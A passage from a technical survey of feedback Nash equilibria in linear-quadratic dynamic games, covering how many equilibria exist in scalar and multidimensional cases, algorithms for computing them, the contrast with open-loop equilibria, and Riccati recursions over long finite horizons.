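and player 2's is the same with the indices swapped. Each is a polynomial of degree three in the two gains together. Bézout's theorem, which bounds the number of common solutions by the product of the degrees, therefore allows up to nine. Many of these are complex or leave the system unstable.

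To find the real solutions, Salizzoni and colleagues compute a Gröbner basis, an equivalent system of polynomials with the same solutions that is easier to solve. This generalises the elimination used to solve linear equations. For example, if x + y = 5 and xy = 6, multiplying the first equation by y and subtracting the second gives y² − 5y + 6 = 0, which no longer contains x. This can be solved for y, and the first equation then gives x. Buchberger's algorithm does this elimination systematically for any set of polynomials.

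Macaulay2, a program for symbolic algebra, turned the two conditions into ten equations, one of which contains only k₂:

a k₂⁵ + (1 + σ₂ − σ₁ − 5a²/2)k₂⁴ + 2a(a² + σ₁ − σ₂ − 1)k₂³ + C k₂² − aσ₂²k₂ + a²σ₂²/2 = 0

C stands for a longer expression in a, σ₁ and σ₂. The calculation is exact. Every equilibrium gives a root of this polynomial, so one can find all the equilibria by computing the roots numerically and keeping those that satisfy both original conditions and the stability requirement.

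In the hand-solved game with a = 5 and both weights equal to 1, the polynomial is

5k⁵ − 61.5k⁴ + 240k³ − 289k² − 5k + 12.5

It factors into k² − 4.8k + 1, whose roots are the unequal gains, and 2.5 times the cubic for equal gains. The five roots are −0.199, 0.218, 2.338, 4.582 and 5.361. The first and last are the unstable solutions of the cubic, and the middle three are the equilibrium gains.

There are never more than three equilibria because two of the polynomial's five roots always lie outside the range of possible equilibrium gains. A player's best reply has the same sign as a − kⱼ, the growth factor left by the other player, and is smaller in size. If a is positive, both equilibrium gains must therefore lie between 0 and a. At k₂ = 0 the polynomial has the positive value a²σ₂²/2, and it tends to minus infinity on the left, so it has a negative root. At k₂ = a it has the negative value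 −a²(1 + σ₁)²/2, and it tends to plus infinity on the right, so it has a root above a.

We can prove that an equilibrium exists without using a polynomial. Let f(k₁) be player 1's best response to player 2's best response to k₁. Then f(0) > 0 and f(a) < a. Best responses vary continuously, so f(k₁) = k₁ for some k₁ between 0 and a. This k₁ and player 2's best response to it form an equilibrium.

Salizzoni and colleagues use the discriminant to get conditions for fewer than three equilibria. The discriminant is a number computed from a polynomial's coefficients that is zero exactly when two roots coincide. A fifth-degree polynomial with a negative discriminant has three real roots. Here, two of them lie outside the range from 0 to a, so the equilibrium is unique. If the discriminant is zero, there are at most two equilibria.

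A positive discriminant doesn't settle how many equilibria there are, because the polynomial then has five real roots but the extra pair may lie outside the range. In the game with equal weights of 1, the discriminant is negative for a between √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 and √2 + 1 ≈ 2.414, and positive on both sides. Above 2.414, the extra roots are the unequal equilibrium gains. Below 0.414, they are negative (−0.376 and −2.657 at a = 0.3), and the equilibrium is still unique. Salizzoni and colleagues saw the same pattern in their numerical tests with unequal weights.

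They also tried the three-player case, where the conditions become three cubics in three unknowns with up to 27 solutions, but Macaulay2 did not appear to converge. They attribute this to the complexity of Buchberger's algorithm, which grows exponentially. The proof does not extend to three players because the bounds on the gains come from a lemma about two-player best replies, so an exact count for more players requires a different method.

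### Curves for any number of players in discrete time

*Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar two-player linear-quadratic discrete-time dynamic games* (Nortmann, Monti and colleagues, 2023) uses geometric arguments similar to Engwerda's curves to derive conditions for zero, one, two or three equilibria. Nortmann and colleagues then extended the approach to N players.

Let ξ = (1/c − c)/2, where c is again the closed-loop factor. The equilibrium condition kᵢ + σᵢ/kᵢ = 1/c − c becomes

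kᵢ² − 2ξkᵢ + σᵢ = 0, so kᵢ = ξ ± √(ξ² − σᵢ)

The variable ξ has the same role as the decay rate d. A large ξ means a small c and a state that dies out fast. Solving the definition of ξ for the stable value of c gives c = √(ξ² + 1) − ξ when c is positive. Since a is the sum of c and all the gains,

a = (N − 1)ξ + √(ξ² + 1) ± √(ξ² − σ₁) ± … ± √(ξ² − σ_N)

Nortmann and colleagues call the right-hand side, for a fixed choice of signs, an auxiliary function. A horizontal line at height a meets the graph of an auxiliary function at ξ exactly when c and the gains computed from ξ add up to a. The closed loop is then stable and every player's condition holds, so the meeting point gives an equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium with c > 0 corresponds to some ξ and some choice of signs. Negative values of ξ correspond to negative c, and they give the equilibria for negative a when all weights are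 positive.

The formula differs from the continuous-time one only by the term √(ξ² + 1). Far to the right, a curve with m plus signs has slope 2m. Every curve except the one with only minus signs therefore rises without bound, and a high enough line crosses each rising curve once, so a strongly unstable system has 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria. Later papers, including one by Salizzoni and colleagues, cite this number as the maximum for every a, but the theorem covers only |a| much larger than 1. Among these discrete-time results, only the upper bound of three equilibria for two players is proved for all a.

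If the system is stable without control and no weight is negative, there is exactly one equilibrium. For positive a, each square root √(ξ² − σᵢ) is at most ξ, so every curve with at least one plus sign has height at least √(ξ² + 1) and never goes below 1. The curve with only minus signs falls steadily towards 0 from a starting point of at least 1, so a line at a height between 0 and 1 crosses it once. Since ξ is at least √σ₁, the same bound gives a unique equilibrium for every a below √(1 + σ₁), which includes some unstable systems.

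Nortmann and colleagues illustrate both results with three players whose weights are 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The game has one equilibrium at a = 0.3 and seven at a = −5.

The requirement ξ ≥ √σ₁ also limits how slowly the state can die out. At any equilibrium,

|c| ≤ √(σ₁ + 1) − √σ₁

For σ₁ = 0.1 the limit is 0.733, so the state shrinks by at least a quarter at each step. One player who cares a lot about the state is enough to guarantee fast decay, whatever the other players' objectives are.

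If two players have the same weight σ and opposite signs, their square roots cancel, so the formula still gives a height for ξ below √σ₁, even though the two players' gains are complex there. Nortmann and colleagues draw such curves down towards ξ = 0 and state the decay bound using the largest weight that no other player shares. But points on this part of the curve are not equilibria. With two players, both weights equal to 1, and a = 2, the line meets the cancelled curve at ξ = 0.75, where the gains would be 0.75 ± √(−0.4375), and solving the game by hand gives only one equilibrium, which is not this point. Once such crossings are discarded, the bound holds with the largest weight of all, as Cavalagli and colleagues state it.

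The game can also have no equilibrium. Suppose every state weight is zero and a = 1. Without control the state stays where it is, which counts as unstable. If player 1 alone uses a small gain k, the state decays to zero at a cost to player 1 of k/(2 − k). Player 1 always prefers a smaller positive gain, but a gain of zero no longer stabilises the system, so no best reply exists. Nortmann and colleagues show that the same happens for any number of players.

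### What changes from continuous to discrete time

For positive weights, the scalar results look almost the same in continuous and discrete time, but they are harder to prove in discrete time. There, a player's gain is not a linear function of its cost coefficient pᵢ (the scalar version of Pᵢ), which makes the coupled equations cubic in the unknowns instead of quadratic, as Nortmann and colleagues point out. Possieri and Sassano had earlier used Gröbner bases in continuous time. Their method relied on the linear relation, as Salizzoni and colleagues note, so it does not carry over.

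Continuous and discrete time also differ when weights can be negative. In continuous time, a positive weight on effort is enough to make a solution of the equations a true minimum for each player. In discrete time, the condition rᵢ + bᵢ²pᵢ > 0 is also needed. If it fails, a larger action can reduce later costs by more than it adds to the current cost, and the player has no best finite action. Nortmann and colleagues prove that the condition holds at every stable solution if all the σᵢ exceed −1.

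A strongly stable system has a unique equilibrium in continuous time whatever the signs of the weights, but it can have several in discrete time. Nortmann and colleagues show this with an example and give conditions on the weights under which the equilibrium is still unique. In their example, the weights are 0.1, −0.8 and −0.9. At a = 0.3 the state would shrink by 70 per cent a step with no control, yet the game has three equilibria.

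Positive weights on the state therefore guarantee that an equilibrium exists, make the extra condition on pᵢ automatic, and ensure that the equilibrium is unique when the uncontrolled system is stable. They also make every equilibrium stabilising, because a player facing an infinite cost could instead choose the gain a − kⱼ, which brings the state to zero in one step. A player with zero weight on the state has a cost that depends only on its own effort, and may prefer to do nothing while the state grows. Nortmann and colleagues allow zero weights and so have to restrict the players to stabilising gains. In practice, requiring positive weights is a minor restriction, because they can be arbitrarily small.

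### Discounting and equilibria that do not stabilise

With a discount factor γ, the condition for an equilibrium becomes kᵢ + σᵢ/kᵢ = 1/(γc) − c. Cavalagli and colleagues point out that replacing a by a√γ, each gain kᵢ by kᵢ√γ and each weight σᵢ by γσᵢ gives a game without discounting. Every theorem on the number of equilibria applies to this rescaled game.

Stability is the exception, because a stable rescaled game guarantees only a finite discounted cost. For example, with two identical players, σ = 0.01, γ = 0.5 and a = 1.2, the equal equilibrium has gains of about 0.0186 and a closed-loop factor of about 1.163, so the state grows by about 16 per cent every step. Each player's cost is still finite, at about 0.032, because the squared state grows by only about 35 per cent each step while discounting halves its weight.

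The decay bound explains why a large enough weight for one player rules this out. In the original variables, the bound is c ≤ √(σ₁ + 1/γ) − √σ₁, and the right-hand side is below 1 exactly when σ₁ exceeds the threshold (1 − γ)²/(4γ²). This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Cavalagli and colleagues tested seven players with weights between 0.1 and 0.2 and a = 5, for which the condition fails at discount factors up to about 0.5. They found equilibria that do not stabilise the system at low γ, and the two counts came to agree as γ rose.

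Counts in discounted games also depend on the restriction to linear policies. *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* (Bressan and Nguyen, 2016) shows that a continuous-time discounted game with a one-dimensional state generically has either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many. When the weights are positive, only finitely many equilibria are linear, so if there are infinitely many, all but finitely many are nonlinear.

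### Computing every equilibrium

The curves lead to an algorithm, which Cavalagli and colleagues give for discounted games with any number of players. For each of the 2ᴺ choices of signs, it solves a single equation for the sum of all the gains. That sum determines c, which together with the signs determines each player's gain. The algorithm then discards solutions that violate the decay bound. Cavalagli and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it is the first complete algorithm for this class of games.

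As printed, though, it looks for only one root per choice of signs, and a choice can have more than one. With two players, σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 0.5, no discounting and a = 3, the game has three equilibria, with gains (k₁, k₂) of about (2.505, 0.184), (0.851, 1.738) and (0.597, 2.026). The last two share the same signs, minus for player 1 and plus for player 2, because the line at height 3 crosses the curve for that choice on both sides of a minimum. A solver that returns a single root for each choice therefore finds only two of the three equilibria. Searching each curve for all its crossings fixes this. The problem disappears for very unstable systems, because the line then crosses each rising curve once.

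If the players are identical, only the number of players on each sign matters. Suppose m of the N players have the larger gain. Their curve is

(N − 1)ξ + √(ξ² + 1) + (2m − N)√(ξ² − σ)

and every crossing stands for as many equilibria as there are ways to choose those m players. Cavalagli and colleagues use this structure in a second algorithm, which solves about N/2 equations instead of 2ᴺ. Their count of equilibria for identical players rests on an assumption that they support with numerical evidence but do not prove. They write a single equation for each division of the players into two groups, with gains k and σ/k, and assume that it has two admissible roots, except that for two groups of equal size both roots give the same equilibria.

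The missing proof follows from the shape of the curves. If m is at least N/2, the curve rises throughout. If m is between 1 and N/2, the curve is convex, because 2m − N is negative, √(ξ² − σ) is concave and √(ξ² + 1) is convex. It falls steeply at first and eventually rises, so it has a single minimum. The curves for m and N − m start at the same point, and joined there they form one valley. A line above the valley's lowest point meets it exactly twice, and a line below that point never meets it. In an equal division the two sides of the valley are mirror images, so both roots describe the same equilibria.

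For identical players the number of equilibria therefore jumps as a grows. With seven players, σ = 0.5 and no discounting, the formula gives these counts:

| Value of a | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 3.87 | 1 |
| 3.87 to 4.96 | 15 |
| 4.96 to 5.41 | 57 |
| Above 5.41 | 127 |

For example, the first jump adds seven equilibria for each of the two crossings, and in each of these equilibria one player has the larger gain and the other six have the smaller. Cavalagli and colleagues prove that the game has the maximum number of equilibria whenever |a| is at least (N − 1)√σ + √(σ + 1/γ), which is about 5.47 here. This threshold is exact when the number of players is even, and for two players it equals the threshold in the game solved by hand.

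Cavalagli and colleagues also counted equilibria for seven players of different types. Three players shared one weight, three shared another, and the seventh had a weight of 0.5. The two shared weights varied between 0.1 and 2. The counts ranged from 1 to 127. They were highest when the players had similar weights, and fell as the weights moved apart or as some players cared more about the state. If the solver returned only one root per choice of signs, some of the counts between the extremes may be too low.

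Listing every equilibrium takes 128 equations for seven players and more than a million for twenty. Engwerda's *A numerical algorithm to find all feedback Nash equilibria* (2015) has the same limit in continuous time, because it recasts the scalar equations as an eigenvalue problem for a matrix whose size grows exponentially with the number of players. The second algorithm of Cavalagli and colleagues avoids this growth when the players are identical. When players differ and the weights are positive, checking whether the equilibrium is unique takes much less computation than listing all equilibria, because a few of the lowest curves determine the answer in both discrete and continuous time.

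## What is known when the state has several dimensions

The scalar results depend on the players affecting one another only through the closed-loop factor c. When the state has n coordinates, c becomes an n × n matrix, and nobody has found a general way to reduce the problem to one unknown so that the equilibria are easy to count. No theorem gives the number of equilibria from the game's matrices or guarantees in general that one exists. The 2026 counts by Cavalagli and colleagues cover only scalar states. Researchers have sufficient conditions for special classes of games, examples with infinitely many equilibria, and a fuller theory of the open-loop version.

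### Why the scalar method fails

The coupled Riccati equations look simplest when written in terms of the closed-loop matrix Ā. The condition for player i's best reply becomes

Kᵢ = Rᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢĀ

and its cost-to-go matrix satisfies

Pᵢ = Qᵢ + ĀᵀPᵢĀ + ĀᵀPᵢBᵢRᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢĀ

For a given Ā, each player's equation contains only its own Pᵢ, just as each scalar condition contained only c and the player's own gain. In the scalar case the equation is quadratic, and its two roots correspond to the plus and minus signs in the formula for kᵢ. With matrices, it can have infinitely many solutions.

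To see how, take two copies of the hand-solved game with a = 5. The state has two coordinates, A = 5I, and each player has a two-coordinate action that it adds to the state, so B₁ = B₂ = I. All weights are identity matrices. Each coordinate is a separate scalar game with three equilibria, so the combined game has at least nine equilibria with diagonal gains. In one of them, player 1 does most of the work on the first coordinate and player 2 does most of it on the second:

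K₁ = [4.582 0; 0 0.218] and K₂ = [0.218 0; 0 4.582]

Rotating the state and both players' actions by the same angle changes neither the dynamics nor the costs, so for any rotation matrix U, the gains UK₁Uᵀ and UK₂Uᵀ also form an equilibrium. Every angle between 0 and 90 degrees gives a different equilibrium, in which player 1 supplies most of the control along one direction and player 2 along the perpendicular direction. The closed-loop matrix Ā is 0.2I at every angle, so it does not determine the players' gains. In the scalar game a player had to choose a sign, but here the directions along which each sign applies also matter.

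The rotation argument requires the two coordinates to be interchangeable. If A has 5 and 4 on its diagonal, the argument fails, but the nine diagonal equilibria remain, slightly changed. Similarly, n independent copies of a scalar game with N players can have at least (2ᴺ − 1)ⁿ equilibria, which is 343 for three players and three coordinates.

The scalar derivation also reorders products and divides by the gains. Matrices do not generally commute, and a gain matrix is usually not square, so neither step works in several dimensions. *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* limits its dynamical analysis to the scalar case because the coupled equations for feedback equilibria are inherently nonlinear, unlike those for open-loop equilibria.

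### Obstacles to proving existence

A scalar game with positive weights always has an equilibrium. When the state has several dimensions, a continuous-time game can have no equilibrium, exactly one, or several, a result that Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour credit to Engwerda's 2005 textbook, *LQ Dynamic Optimization and Differential Games*. In discrete time, according to Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, nobody has extended the scalar existence conditions to states with several dimensions.

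One obstacle is that the linear system that gives the players' gains for known cost matrices may have no unique solution. For two scalar players with unit input coefficients, its determinant is r₁r₂ + r₁p₂ + r₂p₁, which is positive when the weights are. With two coordinates, the determinant can be zero even if both cost matrices are positive definite, as in the finite game whose last-step conditions contradict each other. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour knew of no conditions on the game's matrices that guarantee a nonzero determinant. Huang and colleagues have since given some, but these apply only to a narrow range of games.

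The scalar existence proof for two players also uses the fact that each player can stabilise the system whatever the other does. This can fail when the state has several coordinates. Suppose A = 2I and player i can act only on coordinate i. If player 2 lets the second coordinate grow, player 1 cannot stop it, and no reply gives player 1 a finite cost. A best reply therefore exists only for some of the other player's gains, and the set of such gains need not be convex. Brouwer's theorem, a standard tool for proving that a solution exists, needs a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself. In the two-player scalar game, the interval from 0 to a was such a set. Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour say that their bounds on best replies cannot be extended beyond the two-player scalar game.

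If some Qᵢ is only positive semidefinite, some directions of the state may not enter player i's cost directly, and even checking a candidate solution becomes harder. The standard theorem requires that any growing part of the state affect player i's cost when the others play their equilibrium gains, so whether it applies depends on the equilibrium itself. For example, let A = [0.5 1; 0 2], and let player 1's state cost depend only on the first coordinate. The second coordinate doubles at every step and feeds into the first, so its growth raises player 1's cost. But if player 2 can control the first coordinate and uses the gain [0 1], this cancels the link, and the growth no longer affects player 1's cost.

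Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour note that in such cases a player's Riccati equation may have several positive semidefinite solutions, and the optimal one may not stabilise the system. They suggest either adding a small multiple of the identity to Qᵢ, which slightly changes the game, or checking detectability after computing a solution. Monti and colleagues give conditions on the game's matrices alone under which any feedback equilibrium, if one exists, is stabilising. Their conditions are more general than those in Başar and Olsder's textbook.

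### The refuted uniqueness claim

Li and Gajic claimed uniqueness in a 1995 book chapter on solving the coupled Riccati equations by repeatedly solving Lyapunov equations, the linear equations that give the cost of a fixed policy. According to Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, they claimed that there is a unique Nash equilibrium whenever the system is stabilisable and detectable.

Engwerda disproved this claim with scalar games, in a 1998 conference paper and a 2000 article in *Automatica*. One counterexample that can be checked with the scalar formulas is dx/dt = 2x + u₁ + u₂, with all weights equal to 1. Each player can stabilise this system alone and has an objective that penalises any nonzero state, so both conditions hold, but the game has three equilibria. In one, both gains are about 1.549, and in the other two they are about 3.732 and 0.268, in either order. A scalar game is a matrix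 game with n = 1, so the general claim is false. Independent copies of this game give counterexamples in every dimension.

The refutation leaves open whether stronger conditions can ensure uniqueness. When the state is scalar and the weights are positive, the equilibrium is unique if the system is stable without control. No similar general result is known for states with several dimensions.

### Games that are guaranteed an equilibrium

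Papavassilopoulos, Medanic and Cruz gave the first sufficient conditions for a Nash equilibrium to exist in two-player, infinite-horizon, continuous-time games in *On the existence of Nash strategies and solutions to coupled riccati equations* (1979).

Proofs are easier when the players hardly interact. Mukaidani's *A Numerical Analysis of the Nash Strategy for Weakly Coupled Large-Scale Systems* studies large systems whose subsystems are weakly linked. Without the links, the problem splits into independent one-player regulators, each with its own Riccati equation. Mukaidani uses the Newton–Kantorovich theorem to show that, with weak links, the coupled equations have a unique, positive semidefinite solution, and that a version of Newton's method converges to it quadratically. The theorem guarantees a solution near a good starting guess and rules out others within a certain distance of it,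 but on its own it does not exclude solutions further away.

Huang and colleagues give an explicit test for discrete-time games with any number of players. Suppose the players pay for the state directly, and measure matrices by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A stable equilibrium exists if

‖A‖ + 5κ Σᵢ‖Bᵢ‖ < 1, with κ = √(q·R̄)/r

Here q is the largest norm of any Qᵢ, r is the smallest weight that any player puts on its own action, and R̄ is the largest total weight that any player puts on all the players' actions. (The full theorem also covers players who pay for an output that depends on their actions, and players with different discount factors.)

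The test is very strict. For two players with ‖A‖ = 0.5, input matrices of norm 1 and action weights of 1, it requires the norm of each Qᵢ to be below 0.0025. Under the same assumptions but with a scalar state, a unique equilibrium exists for any positive state weights. Huang and colleagues describe their conditions as conservative. They prove uniqueness only among equilibria whose cost matrices lie below a bound, which is 2q/(1 − ‖A‖²) for this kind of game.

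Additive Gaussian noise leaves the equilibrium conditions unchanged, as Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) note in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear–Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*. Noise changes them only if its size depends on the state or the actions. For noise that grows with both, the paper proves that solving a set of coupled stochastic Riccati equations is necessary and sufficient for a linear feedback equilibrium, but this does not show that a solution exists. The formula for each player's gain contains the other players' gains and an inverse that involves Pᵢ. Control-dependent noise therefore gives continuous-time games the complication that makes discrete-time games harder.

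Günther and colleagues apply their result to the inverse problem of inferring the players' costs from their observed behaviour. Many sets of cost weights can be consistent with the same equilibrium.

### A stable system with infinitely many equilibria

The uniqueness bound of Huang and colleagues matters in practice, because one of their own examples satisfies all their conditions and still has infinitely many stabilising equilibria. It has four players and three state coordinates, and it is stable without control. The example is built from a smaller game with a scalar state and two players:

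z(t+1) = 0.95 z(t) + 0.01 (α(t) + β(t))

The players choose α and β. The first player's cost at each step is (0.0196z − 0.002(α + β))² + 0.1α² + 0.5β², and the second player's is the same with α and β swapped. The discount factor is 0.99. This game has three symmetric equilibria. In the one with the lowest cost, both players do almost nothing, and the coefficient p of each player's cost-to-go is between 0.003 and 0.004. In the one with the highest cost, p is between 219 and 221, and both players use a gain of about 14.4. The construction does not need the third equilibrium, for which p is about 123.

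The equilibrium with the highest cost persists because each player's cost function puts a large weight on the other's effort. The other player acts strongly when the state is nonzero, so each player has a reason to push the state towards zero quickly, which itself takes strong action. The scalar theorem that a stable system has only one equilibrium does not apply, since it assumes that neither player's cost function penalizes the other's actions.

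Huang and colleagues take two copies of this game and choose the lowest-cost equilibrium in one direction of a plane and the highest-cost one in the perpendicular direction. The combined game is the same in every direction of the plane, so they can rotate this arrangement by any angle from 0 to 90 degrees. In the full game, players 1 and 2 have the same quadratic costs and push in perpendicular directions, so they are equivalent to one player with a two-coordinate action. Players 3 and 4 form another such pair, whose directions are turned about 37 degrees from those of the first. A third state coordinate shrinks by a quarter at each step whatever the players do, and slightly affects the two coordinates in the plane. For each rotation angle, a set of linear equations uniquely determines how the players should respond to the third coordinate.

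The players also want the output to stay near fixed targets, called references, which differ between players. Their policies are therefore affine, uᵢ = −Kᵢx + Lᵢ, and the references determine only the constants Lᵢ. Huang and colleagues show that for every angle, exactly one set of constants completes the equilibrium, so the infinite family comes from the rotation, not the references. If all the references were zero, the constants would also be zero and the game would have infinitely many linear equilibria.

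Every equilibrium in the family has a cost matrix with norm above 219, while the uniqueness result covers only norms up to about 0.009. The result therefore still holds, and the Riccati recursion from zero terminal costs selects the one equilibrium within that bound.

Bressan and Nguyen also found games with infinitely many equilibria, but those games have a scalar state and the equilibrium policies are nonlinear. With a two-dimensional state, a game can have infinitely many equilibria with linear policies. Both rotation examples rely on exact symmetry between directions, and neither shows how common such infinite families of equilibria are in games without that symmetry.

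### Computing the equilibria

For continuous-time games, Possieri and Sassano (2015), in *An algebraic geometry approach*, reduce the search for all stabilising feedback equilibria to finding the zeros of one polynomial in one variable. In principle, the method works for any number of players and any state dimension. As in the scalar case, the polynomial comes from eliminating unknowns from the coupled Riccati equations, which in continuous time are quadratic in the entries of the matrices Pᵢ.

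Elimination becomes difficult very quickly, because the number of candidates grows with both the players and the dimension. A symmetric n × n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, so N players have N·n(n + 1)/2 unknowns and as many quadratic equations. Bézout's theorem allows up to 2 to that power isolated solutions, including complex ones. For two players this gives:

| State dimension | Unknowns | Upper bound on candidates |
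|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

Most of these candidates may be complex or unstable, and a computer must rule those out. In discrete time, Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour could not finish ruling them out even for a scalar game with three players.

A nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots, so a method that finds equilibria from those roots can list every equilibrium only if there are finitely many. The rotated families are infinite, so a solver may find some of their members but cannot list them all.

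An alternative is to compute an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can lower its cost by more than a limited amount by deviating. Nortmann and Mylvaganam (2023) do this for discrete-time games. According to Huang and colleagues, Nortmann and Mylvaganam rewrite the coupled Riccati equations as a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints require certain matrices to be positive semidefinite. This makes an approximate equilibrium easier to compute than an exact one, but the program is non-convex, so a solver is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Finding an approximate equilibrium also does not show how many exact equilibria exist, and in general it need not be close to any of them.

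### How open-loop equilibria differ

In an open-loop equilibrium, the players commit to schedules of actions, and the conditions become linear. The standard tool is Pontryagin's minimum principle, which gives each player a costate λᵢ(t), half the rate at which its remaining cost rises with the state at time t. With the others' schedules fixed,

λᵢ(t) = Qᵢx(t) + Aᵀλᵢ(t+1) and uᵢ(t) = −Rᵢ⁻¹Bᵢᵀλᵢ(t+1)

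If the costate is proportional to the state, λᵢ(t) = Mᵢx(t), a constant gain produces the same actions. The open-loop and feedback conditions then look nearly identical:

| | Matrix equation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Mᵢ = Qᵢ + AᵀMᵢĀ | Rᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀMᵢĀ |
| Feedback | Pᵢ = Qᵢ + A₋ᵢᵀPᵢĀ | Rᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢĀ |

The only difference is that A₋ᵢ replaces A. A₋ᵢ includes the other players' reactions to the state, which are absent under open loop. With a single player, A₋ᵢ equals A and the two conditions are the same. With more players, Mᵢ is generally not symmetric, which is why Monti and colleagues describe the open-loop conditions as asymmetric coupled equations. Monti and colleagues also characterise all open-loop equilibria of the infinite-horizon, discrete-time game and state when a feedback rule can reproduce one.

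Such a rule is still not a feedback equilibrium. It reproduces the planned actions as long as everyone follows the plan, but a player that knew the others would respond to the state through their gains would usually want to change its own gain. Monti and colleagues point out that a feedback equilibrium remains an equilibrium from every starting state, and also after a disturbance moves the state off its expected path.

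In the hand-solved game with a = 5, the open-loop equation has one stabilising solution. Each player's gain is about 2.408, compared with 2.338 at the equal feedback equilibrium, and each player's cost is 7.04 instead of 7.22. Under feedback, a player who makes slightly less effort leaves a larger state, and the other player responds with more effort, so each has a reason to do less. Open-loop schedules remove this incentive, and here they bring both players' costs to within 0.1 per cent of the lowest they could reach by cooperating.

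This game nevertheless has infinitely many open-loop equilibria. Starting from x(0) = 1, they are

u₁(t) = −2.408·(0.185)ᵗ − d·(0.2)ᵗ and u₂(t) = −2.408·(0.185)ᵗ + d·(0.2)ᵗ

for any number d. The two terms with d cancel in the state. If player 1 changes its schedule by v(t), the unstable state still returns to zero only if the sum of v(t)/5ᵗ is zero. For any such change, the term with d has no first-order effect on player 1's cost, so every d gives an equilibrium. At d = 1 the players pay about 13.08 and 3.08. Only the schedules with d = 0 correspond to constant gains.

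When the costs are convex, the open-loop equilibrium conditions are linear in the players' schedules, so any weighted average of two equilibria from the same starting state is also an equilibrium. An open-loop game of this kind therefore has no equilibrium, one, or infinitely many, whereas a feedback game can have three or seven.

Older results on infinite-horizon open-loop games assumed that each player could stabilise the system alone. *Open-loop nash equilibria in the non-cooperative infinite-planning horizon LQ game* drops this assumption and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for games that the players can stabilise together. A 2026 extension, *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints*, adds constraints that involve several players at once. It derives necessary conditions for an open-loop equilibrium and shows that they are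 sufficient under further assumptions.

In *Constructive design of open-loop Nash equilibrium strategies that admit a feedback synthesis*, Astolfi and Sassano replace the asymmetric Riccati equations with a fixed-point condition on the combined motion of the state and the costates. Researchers have similarly linked feedback equilibria in continuous time to invariant subspaces, which are sets of directions that a linear system maps into themselves. In *LQ Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon VIs*, Benenati and Grammatico credit this link with much of the field's progress. In *Feedback Nash equilibrium solutions of two-player LQ differential games*, Scarpa, Nortmann and colleagues derive feedback equilibria for two players from an invariant subspace of a system that resembles the open-loop state and costate equations, and use this description to build a gradient descent algorithm.

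Chiu and colleagues bound the gap between open-loop and feedback equilibria using an auxiliary game with altered state costs. The auxiliary game's Riccati equations give the original game's open-loop strategies, so comparing the two games' state costs bounds the difference between the open-loop and feedback strategies. Some costs affect only the feedback equilibrium. Suppose a driver's cost includes a penalty that depends only on another car's position. Under open loop the penalty is constant, because the other car's schedule is fixed. Under feedback the driver can influence it, because the other car reacts to the driver.

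In practice, players may know more than the initial state but less than the full current state. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats open-loop and feedback equilibria as the two extremes of a wider family and covers finite-horizon games between these extremes.

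## Long finite games as a route to infinite-horizon equilibria

One can look for an equilibrium of an infinite-horizon game by solving a long finite game and letting its length grow. With one player this always works, because the Riccati recursion converges to the same matrix from any terminal cost, so the terminal cost affects only the last part of the game. With several players, a finite game has exactly one feedback equilibrium whenever the linear system for the gains has one solution at every step, yet the infinite-horizon game it approximates may have three, 127, or infinitely many equilibria.

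The finite game has one equilibrium for each choice of terminal costs. With several players, the effect of that choice need not fade as the game gets longer, so different terminal costs can lead to different equilibria of the same infinite-horizon game. Some choices can also fail to lead to any equilibrium with constant gains.

### The recursion in the hand-solved game

Take again the game with a scalar state, two players, all weights equal to 1 and a = 5. Suppose that after some step the players' remaining costs are p₁x² and p₂x². Solving the two linear equations for the gains at that step gives

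c = a/(1 + p₁ + p₂) and kᵢ = pᵢc

The cost coefficients one step earlier are then

pᵢ′ = 1 + kᵢ² + c²pᵢ

The three terms penalize the current state, the player's own action and the resulting state. Each step of the recursion moves back one stage from the end of the game. We can therefore treat the recursion as a dynamical system that moves the point (p₁, p₂), and ask where the point is after many steps.

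The answer depends on the terminal weights, which are the starting values of p₁ and p₂. The table compares two nearly identical starts.

| Steps before the end | Both terminal weights 0 | Terminal weights 0 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.25 |
| 2 | 6.56 and 6.56 | 5.74 and 7.65 |
| 4 | 7.22 and 7.22 | 4.86 and 10.15 |
| 6 | 7.22 and 7.22 | 2.60 and 14.87 |
| 8 | 7.22 and 7.22 | 1.26 and 21.05 |
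| 10 | 7.22 and 7.22 | 1.10 and 22.77 |

The recursion reaches the equal equilibrium within four steps when it starts from equal weights. When player 2 puts a tiny extra weight on the final state, the recursion goes to the equilibrium in which player 2 supplies nearly all the control, at a cost of 22.9 against 1.09.

Subtracting one player's equation from the other's shows why:

p₂′ − p₁′ = a²(p₂ − p₁)/(1 + p₁ + p₂)

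The player with the larger terminal weight has the larger cost coefficient at every step. Near the equal equilibrium, each step multiplies the gap between the coefficients by 25/15.45, or about 1.62, while an error that both players share shrinks to less than 1 per cent of its size. The equal equilibrium is therefore a saddle for the recursion, as it is for gradient play. The factor multiplying the gap is a²/(1 + p₁ + p₂), which equals ac. At the equal equilibrium it exceeds 1 exactly when a is above 1 + √2, the same threshold as for gradient play.

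Rounding the two players' numbers differently can also make a computation miss the equal equilibrium. A gap of 10⁻¹⁶ between them, a typical rounding error, takes roughly 77 steps to grow to about 1.

### Terminal costs that reproduce an equilibrium

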